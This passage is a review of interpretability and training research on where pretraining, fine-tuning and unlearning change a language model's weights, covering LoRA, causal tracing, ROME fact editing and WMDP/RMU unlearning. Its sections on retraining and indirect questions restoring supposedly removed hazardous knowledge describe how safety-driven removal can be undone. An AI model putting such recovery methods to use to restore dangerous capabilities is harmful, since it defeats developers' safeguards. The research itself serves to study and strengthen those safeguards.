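# Where training changes a language model: modularity and localisation of the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and preference learning

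## What a training stage changes, and what it means for the change to be local

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. The largest models now have more than a trillion parameters. Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, by far the largest stage, teaches it to predict text from an enormous corpus. In the shorter stages that follow, known together as post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, discourage unwanted answers or improve its mathematics. Each of these stages starts from the weights the previous stage produced and changes them further.

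It is not obvious where in the network these changes sit, but their location matters in practice. A developer who could identify the weights behind a dangerous skill might be able to remove it permanently. If the same weights also support many harmless skills, removing it will damage those too, while training the model not to use the skill may leave it in place for someone else to restore. Adding a skill may also disrupt existing ones. Most of the methods for locating these changes come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

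### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the work of layer l as

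hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ₋₁ is the vector that enters the layer, aₗ the output of its attention heads and fₗ the output of its feed-forward part. Each layer adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream, so what an early layer writes there remains available to later ones.

Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

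The numbers a model computes while processing an input are its activations. They differ with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Much confusion about where a model changed comes from mixing up weights and activations.

### The stages and what they optimise

Pretraining adjusts the weights to maximise the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, which trains the model to give high probability to each token that came next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same objective to example prompts with the desired responses and, as formulated in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), counts only the response tokens. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model generates itself, rather than using fixed targets, and adjusts the weights to raise the expected score.

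In preference learning, the score reflects judgements of which answers people prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets a similar effect without a separate scoring model, by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check provides the score, for example by testing whether a program passes its tests.

A practitioners' rule of thumb, given in *What Broke & Why* (2026), is that pretraining gives knowledge, SFT gives form, preference tuning gives taste, and reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts that the model already makes. In one example, a model's search queries were so malformed before SFT that every attempt failed the format check, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. A few hundred well-formed examples were enough to get some attempts through. *Controllable AI* (2026) likewise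 holds that SFT mostly elicits and formats abilities from pretraining. These claims describe what models output after each stage. They may well be right, but they don't imply that each stage changes different weights, since every stage can change the same ones.

### Four senses of "localised"

The weight update of a training stage is the parameters after the stage minus the parameters before it, Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀, or ΔW = W₁ − W₀ for a single matrix. Δθ has one entry for each of the model's weights. People who call an update localised may mean that it involves few weights, few layers, few directions or one circuit, and an update can have one of these properties without the others.

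An update is sparse if it changes few of the model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) define sparsity as 1 − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖₀ / n, where θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after training, n is the number of weights, and ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. They treat a weight as unchanged if its two values differ by no more than 0.00001, because computers store weights at limited precision. An update that changes many weights by tiny amounts could therefore count as sparse.

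A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The rank of an update to that matrix is the number of independent directions along which the update can shift the output, so a low-rank update can shift it along only a few.

The number of weights that a training stage changes does not determine the rank of its update. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights. If a stage adds 0.1 to each of the 1,000 diagonal entries and changes nothing else, only 0.1% of the weights change, but the update has rank 1,000, the highest possible. It adds 0.1x to the output for any input vector x, so it affects every non-zero input and can push the output in any direction. If the stage instead adds the outer product of two vectors u and v, neither of which contains a zero, the weight in row i and column j changes by uᵢvⱼ. All million weights change, but the update has rank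 one. It adds u(v·x) to the output, which is always a multiple of u, and it has no effect on inputs at right angles to v.

Total size doesn't determine which update is more local either. If every entry of u and v is about 0.056, the outer-product and diagonal updates both have a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of about 3.16. The diagonal update is local if we count changed weights, whereas the outer product is local if we count directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real training, where reinforcement learning produced updates that were sparse yet nearly full-rank.

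Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is designed to produce outer-product updates. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the pretrained matrix W₀ and train only an addition BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. BA is a sum of r outer products, so its rank is at most r. B starts at zero, so the model begins unchanged. On GPT-3, whose matrices had a full rank of up to 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. With rank four, applied to two of the attention matrices in each layer, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

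Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". Their results show that a low-rank update can be enough, but not that ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, produces one. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares the dominant directions (singular vectors) of the weight matrices that the two methods produce. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusts directions that were already there, while LoRA adds strong new ones that are unlike any in the pretrained matrix.

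*LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA still learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of LoRA's small matrices. Applying LoRA only to the attention matrices worked less well than applying it only to the MLPs, even with about the same number of trainable weights. A model can therefore learn the same task through updates with quite different structures, so the form of an update is weak evidence about what the task required.

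Which layers appear to have changed can also depend on whether one compares their weights or their activations. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared both in six sets of models from three families. They measured how much each layer's weights had changed relative to their original size, and how much the pattern of similarity between the layer's activations and those of the rest of the network had shifted. After reasoning training, the shift in activations peaked within one unbroken span covering 15 to 35% of the layers, but the weight changes had no such peak. Across twelve comparisons, half of them with instruction-tuned models, the median correlation between the two measures was −0.014.

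*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that medical fine-tuning altered only a small subset of a model's representational subspaces (groups of directions in its activations). The weight update could still be full-rank, because the inputs the model receives in practice may bring out only some of the update's possible effects.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. Rai and colleagues give the example of the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose "Mr Dursley" has appeared once in a passage that now breaks off after "Mr D". One attention head has already recorded, at the earlier "urs", that a "D" came before it. Another head finds that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. The two heads may sit in different layers, so a change confined to one circuit can still cross several layers. Researchers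 also cannot identify circuits from the architecture alone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that neurons, heads and layers are not natural units of function, because many neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things. A feature, usually defined as a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, typically involves many neurons.

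### Local is not the same as modular

A part of a model is modular if one can remove or change it with little effect on what the other parts do. A small part that many skills share is local but not modular. A change can also be modular without being local. For example, a LoRA update can change every weight in a matrix, yet subtracting the update BA restores the original matrix exactly. This subtraction undoes everything the fine-tuning did, and removing one skill while keeping the rest is much harder.

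There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a change can be completely local. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so features must overlap. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) concludes that no subset of the parameters can completely isolate a target capability, and that any edit will leak into general features. If superposition holds, some leakage looks unavoidable, but only experiments can show how much there is and whether anyone would notice it.

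*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests directly whether a change in the late layers works by itself. It cuts a base model and its fine-tuned descendant at the same depth and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. The score is the logit of the token that the descendant prefers minus the logit of the token that the base prefers, at the first point where the two models disagree. Δ_B is the gain in this score from replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's when the early layers come from the base model, and Δ_D is the gain from the same swap when the early layers come from the descendant. The difference C = Δ_D − Δ_B is close to zero if the late change works by itself and positive if it depends on earlier changes.

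For OpenMath2, a mathematical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers' gain on mathematical prompts was 3.43 logits after the base model's early layers (Δ_B) and 3.28 after its own (Δ_D), so the late layers did not need early layers changed by the mathematical training. Across five instruction-tuned models, the average gain was 0.76 after the base model's early layers and 2.44 after their own. An analyst who looked only inside the finished models could have reported a late-layer change in every case. Zhou also trained pairs of LoRA models on identical answers, requested either in ordinary words or by meaningless codes. The codes raised the dependence on earlier layers by 5.56 logits in one base model and 4.18 in another, so the target outputs alone do not determine how much the late layers depend on earlier ones.

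Lee and colleagues used a cruder test of separability. They copied the span of layers where activations had shifted most from each reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned model of the same architecture, with no further training. Accuracy rose by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on average across three sets of mathematics problems, although two of the six models got slightly worse on one set. The instruction-tuned models still solved 91.9% of the problems they could solve before, compared with 82.2% when the copied layers came from elsewhere. Most of the reasoning-trained models' advantage in factual recall did not transfer. This is decent evidence that part of the reasoning gain can be transferred without much of the factual recall, but the copied layers are not cleanly separable, since inserting them made the models fail about one in twelve of the problems they could already solve.

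Separability also depends on how an update affects cases outside its intended scope. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that a model may learn a new fact and then over-apply it to related false cases, or learn a rule and follow it where it is irrelevant. The effects of such an update are too broad, even if it changes few weights.

### Capability and behaviour

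A behaviour is what a model outputs in a given situation. A capability is what someone can make it do, with a suitable prompt or a little further training, whether or not it normally does so. A model that declines to explain how to pick a lock, but explains it when the user rephrases the request, has the capability even though it didn't show the behaviour in response to the first request.

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines a capability formally. Each input has a part that identifies the task and a part that holds the data. A model has the capability if, for every input in a stated domain, a linear readout from some layer gives the right answer, even if the final output does not. The definition includes a domain because capabilities have limits. An 8-bit adder, for example, can add only 8-bit numbers.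 However, a readout can succeed on information that the rest of the network ignores, so a model can meet this definition without ever using the skill. The everyday definition avoids that problem but is somewhat vague about how much further training counts as "a little".

### How researchers look for the change

The test that takes the least compute is to compare a model's weights before and after a stage. The difference gives the exact update, whose sparsity, rank and size can be measured in each layer. These measurements don't measure what the changed weights do, and a small change to some weights can affect the model's behaviour more than a large change elsewhere.

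Ablation means switching off a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to an average, and seeing what stops working. If a behaviour breaks, the component was probably necessary for it, but the break may also come from feeding the network a value that never occurs in normal use. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that backup behaviour can hide a component's normal role in this kind of test.

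A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the input is in French. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the network may not use it.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. A researcher runs a model on "The capital city of France is", runs it again on the same sentence about Italy, and replaces one component's activation in the Italian run with its value from the French run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component is enough to partly restore the French answer, at least for this pair of prompts. However, patching may put the model in a state that no ordinary input would produce. Zhou's four combinations apply the same idea across two models, which works only if they share an architecture.

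Researchers use the relearning test when a model seems to have lost a skill. They retrain the model briefly on that skill and compare its progress with that of a model that never had it. Much faster relearning suggests that something useful survived, but does not show where. Slow relearning does not prove that the skill was deleted, because a different prompt or different training data might still bring it back.

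### Wrapped, deleted or passed over

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, ask how fundamentally fine-tuning changes a model's mechanisms and capabilities. Several studies they review suggest that it adds only a thin wrapper around what the model learned in pretraining. Lin and colleagues (2023), for example, found that fine-tuning shifted the probabilities of a very small fraction of tokens, mostly related to safety disclaimers and conversational style. Clymer and colleagues (2023), however, found cases where fine-tuning added new capabilities.

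It is also unclear whether fine-tuning can remove unwanted knowledge from a model. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, but pretrained language models resist forgetting, and a skill that seems lost often comes back after a specialised prompt or a little retraining. Anwar and colleagues note that the proposed explanations are based largely on vision models and on smaller language models tuned for single tasks. The questions they leave open include how far pretraining fixes the concepts a model uses, why forgetting is so hard to induce, whether unlearning methods can remove a capability precisely, and how to remove an undesirable capability that is still undiscovered. They also observe that existing techniques for targeted editing all depend on tracing a capability to a few editable components, which may not be possible.

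Jain and colleagues distinguish three things that fine-tuning might do to an unwanted capability. It might add a wrapper, a minimal transformation on top of the capability, such as one that negates the result; they mostly found wrappers in their experiments on small models. It might delete the capability. Or it might amplify another relevant capability, which the model then uses instead. In all three cases the unwanted answer stops appearing, so a test of outputs alone may not tell them apart. The cases differ in what it takes to get the answer back. A wrapped capability returns when someone removes the wrapper or trains it away. If the model is using another capability instead, it needs a prompt or some training that makes it use the original again. The model would have to relearn a deleted capability from scratch.

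## Facts learned in pretraining: locating, editing and removing them

Pretraining teaches a model many facts, but the training objective does not specify which weights should store them. Facts are therefore a good test of whether ordinary training stores information locally. They are small, one question usually shows whether the model can recall a given fact, and researchers can change one fact and check whether related facts stay the same. Since 2022, researchers have learned to rewrite single facts reliably. They have had much less success establishing where a model stores a fact or removing one permanently.

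### Causal tracing on one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that measures which internal states carry a fact. The method represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", the Space Needle is the subject and Seattle is the object. The method runs the model in three ways on a prompt that leaves out the object.

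In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves its activations at every token and layer. In the noisy run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The model then has no clear signal of which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show a case in which it drops from 92.3% to 0.1%. The restored run uses the same noise, but at one token and one layer the researcher puts back the vector saved from the clean run and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried enough information to bring back part of the answer. The researcher repeats this for every token and layer, and compares two quantities:

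total effect = P_clean − P_noisy

indirect effect = P_restored − P_noisy

where each P is the probability of the right object in that run. The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of it one restored vector repairs.

Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the last token of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output its answer there. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Researchers often restore several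 adjacent layers at once, so a peak in the results identifies a range of layers rather than one exact layer.

In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues tested whether the restored vectors acted through the MLPs. They restored a clean vector but held the outputs of later MLPs at that token to their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such pattern. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well. But causal tracing intervenes only on activations, so it cannot show by itself which weights hold the fact.

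### Changing one matrix to change one fact

To test the weights, Meng and colleagues built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes a single matrix W, the second of the two matrices in one MLP layer. Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. When the model reaches the last token of "Space Needle", the layer's neurons have a vector of activations k, and the layer outputs Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which k is the key and Wk is the value.

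The editor first averages the key over a set of short random contexts, which gives k′. It then searches for a value v′ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it writes the new pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

C describes how keys vary together in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying W′ by k′ gives exactly v′ because the denominator cancels, so the layer returns the new value for this subject. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k′. The update is an outer product, so its rank is one.

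Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, such as the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After editing, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model still preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the model prefer the new answer in every case, but it then preferred the correct answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that a small change to one layer can rewrite a fact without much damage to facts about similar subjects.

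However, ROME edits only one fact at a time, and each edit works in only one direction. For example, changing where the model says the Space Needle is does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark.

Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, close to where the causal traces had peaked. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that causal tracing had shown where the facts were stored, but the match was between averages over many facts.

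### Tracing results barely predict where an edit works

Hase and colleagues checked, fact by fact, whether the layers where tracing locates a fact match the layers where editing works. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. Common editing methods change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but tracing located many facts elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. On average, the edits still raised the probability of the new answer by 99% of the largest possible rise at layer 6, and by more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

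The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. In most layers the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was close to zero, although at layer 6 facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

Tracing also explained little in Hase and colleagues' other experiments, which tried three more editing methods and four more goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. This mostly answers the objection that tracing had little variation to explain because ROME succeeds almost everywhere. Tracing was most informative, though still weakly, when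 the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost exactly the situation that tracing creates.

These results show that causal tracing is not a reliable guide to which layer to edit. They also weaken a common argument in interpretability. Researchers often locate a behaviour in a component, change that component, and treat the changed behaviour as proof of the location, but the same change might have worked just as well elsewhere. The results are compatible with Meng and colleagues' finding that MLPs matter at the last subject token, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Facts could also still have locations, because tracing finds where the activations carry a fact during a run, while editing finds where a change in the weights can override it. For example, an edit in layer 6 might write "Paris" into the residual stream strongly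 enough to outweigh whatever the later layers add about Seattle.

### One fact, several routes

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation for the mismatch. They looked for the layers that a model needs to recall one fact, such as that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German. They passed the representation of her name through only some of the layers and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. They then used a search to skip as many layers as possible without changing the answer.

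They ran this on 2,000 facts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding. A third of the Llama paths and 78.6% of the Qwen paths skipped at least one intermediate layer. For about 80% of the facts in each model, the search also found a second path that gave the right answer. These second paths were longer and ended much deeper, at layer 14 on average in Llama, compared with layer 5 for the primary path. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it interferes with any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there.

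They acknowledge that the model may not use the alternative paths in normal operation, since the experiment forces it off its usual path. A layer may also be necessary without containing any part of the fact, because it may only convert the name into a form that a later layer can use. Still, if backup paths work at all, deleting the fact from the usual path may leave another that can retrieve it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) raises a similar concern, with evidence that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks.

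Some recent evidence also supports localisation. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that, for a substantial subset of people and other named entities, a few neurons in the early layers give access to what the model knows about the entity. Suppressing them makes the model lose that knowledge, and activating just one is often enough to steer the model towards facts about the entity. This is compatible with Hochman and colleagues' results, because a neuron that gives access to facts about Angela Merkel is not where the model stores her mother tongue. Suppressing it would presumably make the model lose her birthplace and career as well. Researchers still regard MLPs as a main site of factual storage, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the evidence for this strong. The best current picture is that recall depends heavily on early and middle MLPs, but no single layer holds a typical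 fact.

### Removing hazardous knowledge: WMDP and RMU

Removing a fact has to meet a much higher standard than editing one, which only has to change an answer, because the old answer must not return under another prompt or after more training. Much of the work on removal uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports that the set in use by 2026 is somewhat smaller, with roughly 1,270 questions on biosecurity, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a precursor to it, and experts removed the most sensitive items. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still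 be unable to combine its knowledge into a working weapon.

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, which they call CUT in their description and which later work knows as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It fine-tunes the model on two kinds of text, hazardous and harmless, to reduce

L = ‖h(x_forget) − t‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

averaged over the training texts. Here h is the model's activation at one chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation at the same layer, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a target t, and the second keeps activations on harmless text as they were. In CUT, the target is the original activation shifted in a direction that separates prompts about a novice from prompts about an expert. In RMU, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques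 for Large Language Models* (2025) outlines it, the target is a fixed noise vector. Li and colleagues needed to update only three layers.

Unlearning reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it dropped sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the unlearned models' activations. Because the probes did little better than guessing, Li and colleagues inferred that the method had not merely hidden the knowledge. But a method that scrambles the activations on hazardous text could make a probe fail even if the weights still stored the facts.

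### Retraining on some facts to see whether others return

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a strict definition of removal. For example, if unlearning has removed the year the World Health Organization was founded, the resulting weights should not differ predictably depending on whether the true answer was 1948 or 1949. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

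Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used a version of the relearning test. The test requires facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They divided such facts into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all five, then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The model can't learn the test facts from the retraining facts, so if it recovers the test answers, its weights must still have contained them after unlearning.

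They applied three unlearning methods, mainly to Llama 3 8B. The first was RMU. The second, gradient difference, trains the model to do worse on the unwanted facts and well on other text. The third trains it on random wrong answers. For each method, they calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, in runs where unlearning reduced accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep by no more than 5%.

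Guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so the recovery rate would be well above zero even if unlearning had deleted every fact. The 88% figure is therefore not the share of facts that survived, but it is far above what guessing alone would produce. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, the level of guessing, retraining still recovered much of the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove.

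Facts learned in fine-tuning were harder to recover than pretrained facts for two of the three unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birthdays and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35% for these two methods but still high for the third, RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the two methods may have left little to recover. Many unlearning benchmarks plant facts by fine-tuning because this gives the experimenter more control, but they may make a method look more durable than it would be on pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which would fit the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, but Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

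To check that the test could detect hidden facts, they also built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the answers. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of those birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

The test is less informative when no facts come back, because if a method hid each fact in a separate place, recovering some might not help recover the others. The test also does not apply well to skills such as programming, because training on one part of a skill can teach another. Even so, the test provides good evidence that the methods of 2024 mostly hid pretrained facts rather than removed them.

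### Aiming at the components that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier attempts to edit or remove facts changed the wrong components. Causal tracing and similar methods rank components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues suspected that this ranking favours components that extract a fact and format the answer. Changing those components, they thought, would leave the fact in the residual stream, where another prompt or some retraining could recover it. They therefore targeted the MLPs that look the fact up.

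They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One task was to change which of three sports the model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers and compared the results with those from editing a similar number of parameters chosen by causal tracing or at random.

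Retraining on half of the edited athletes restored as much as 63% of the forgotten information about the other half in models edited at the places causal tracing had picked, but only about 20% in models edited at the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where models chose the new answer more often than with the alternatives, by over 40 percentage points. Probes supported the explanation. After edits guided by causal tracing, the athletes' original sports could still be recovered from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. The probes were least accurate after lookup edits.

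This is the best case in the early literature for localisation as a guide to removal, but the retraining result is narrow. Guo and colleagues could use the retraining test on only one of their tasks. When they changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, retraining on half the players revealed the answer for the rest, because they all had the same original sport. On CounterFact, retraining restored nothing whichever components they had edited, so it could not distinguish between the methods. The one usable test involved few facts and only three possible answers.

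Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. The two groups agree that edits guided by causal tracing often do no better than updating the whole model. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit produced the new answer, whereas Guo and colleagues also measured whether it survived a change of format and some retraining. Many layers may be good enough for changing an answer, but far fewer for removing the old one.

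### How durable removal is in 2026

Methods of localisation are hard to compare because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them.

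They then used three leading unlearning methods to make the models forget half of the groups, and measured how well the size and direction of the weight changes identified the weights holding the target information. Their score is the probability that such a weight ranks above one that does not hold the information, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515. A simple method given the true locations in advance scored 0.915.

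Removal was more durable when the method was given the facts' location. After further training on other people's details, this method leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses, though the best ordinary method resisted equally well for numerical details such as phone numbers. LACUNA shows that a method can suppress an answer very well while changing almost entirely the wrong weights. It cannot show that ordinary pretraining confines facts to particular weights, because Boglioni and colleagues imposed that arrangement. They also cite a 2025 study by Hwiyeong Lee and others, which found that successful unlearning did not depend on targeting the parameters that existing localisation methods pick out.

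Newer unlearning methods resist retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) works on the minor components of a model's representations and uses the same kind of test as Deeb and Roger. Among models that had forgotten to a similar degree, those treated with the new method recovered less of the knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) compares methods from a common starting point of about 40% accuracy on WMDP. Its targeted method, LOCUS, generally slowed recovery more than the alternatives, but accuracy still rose substantially with more retraining, a result the paper describes as "delayed rather than prevented recovery".

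Forgotten facts can also return without any training on them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which further training on harmless text, sometimes on an unrelated topic, restored what a model had supposedly forgotten. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that unlearned facts could still be recovered without giving the model any new knowledge, often more easily through questions that combine several facts than through direct ones. A developer who tests an unlearned model only with direct questions will therefore tend to overestimate how much it has forgotten.

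Researchers can make removed pretrained facts slower and harder to recover, but they have not shown that they can prevent recovery. This matters most for developers who publish their weights, because they cannot stop anyone from retraining the model. A developer who keeps the weights private and controls fine-tuning can get more protection from the same methods, though indirect questions may still draw out the facts.

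Part of the difficulty may lie in the models rather than in the unlearning methods. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and methods fixed. With all three methods, models whose representations overlapped less could forget the target with less damage to other knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data should confine it to chosen parameters from the start, instead of searching for it afterwards.

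## Small models trained to count and tell stories: does the old skill survive?

It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has removed, hidden or created a skill in a large model, because nobody knows exactly which skills the model had before. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by using small models whose skills they had chosen. They made some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights. They trained others, with about 3 million parameters, on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Special tokens at the start of each string set the task, such as counting how often the letter a occurs in the last 40 positions.

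These results are important evidence that fine-tuning adds a small wrapper to what a model can already do. In similar experiments with reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026, post-training also combined old skills into new ones, but only under certain conditions.

### A shortcut through an old skill

Jain and colleagues test for a capability by checking whether a linear readout can find the right answer, f(x), at some layer. Fine-tuning may then teach the model a function g that turns this answer into the one the new task requires, so the model outputs g(f(x)). They call g a wrapper when they can trace it to specific components, which they often found in the later half of the model.

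An old capability f is strongly relevant to a new task if some function g makes g(f(x)) right for every input x the task can include. It is weakly relevant if g(f(x)) is right for the fine-tuning examples but not for the task as a whole. Suppose the task is to continue a film review in the same tone. Recognising the reviewer's overall opinion is strongly relevant, but spotting negative words is only weakly relevant. Negative words are more common in hostile reviews, so spotting them often works, but it fails on a review that begins by calling the film "not bad".

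In the main experiment, they took models that could count a and fine-tuned them to count b, on strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. A model can get all of these examples right by counting a, which is f(x), and adding one, which is g. On a string with 2 a's and 5 b's, this shortcut gives 3 instead of 5. One compiled model, fine-tuned on strings with a fixed difference of this kind, scored 98.3% on new strings with the same difference and 0.2% on strings without it.

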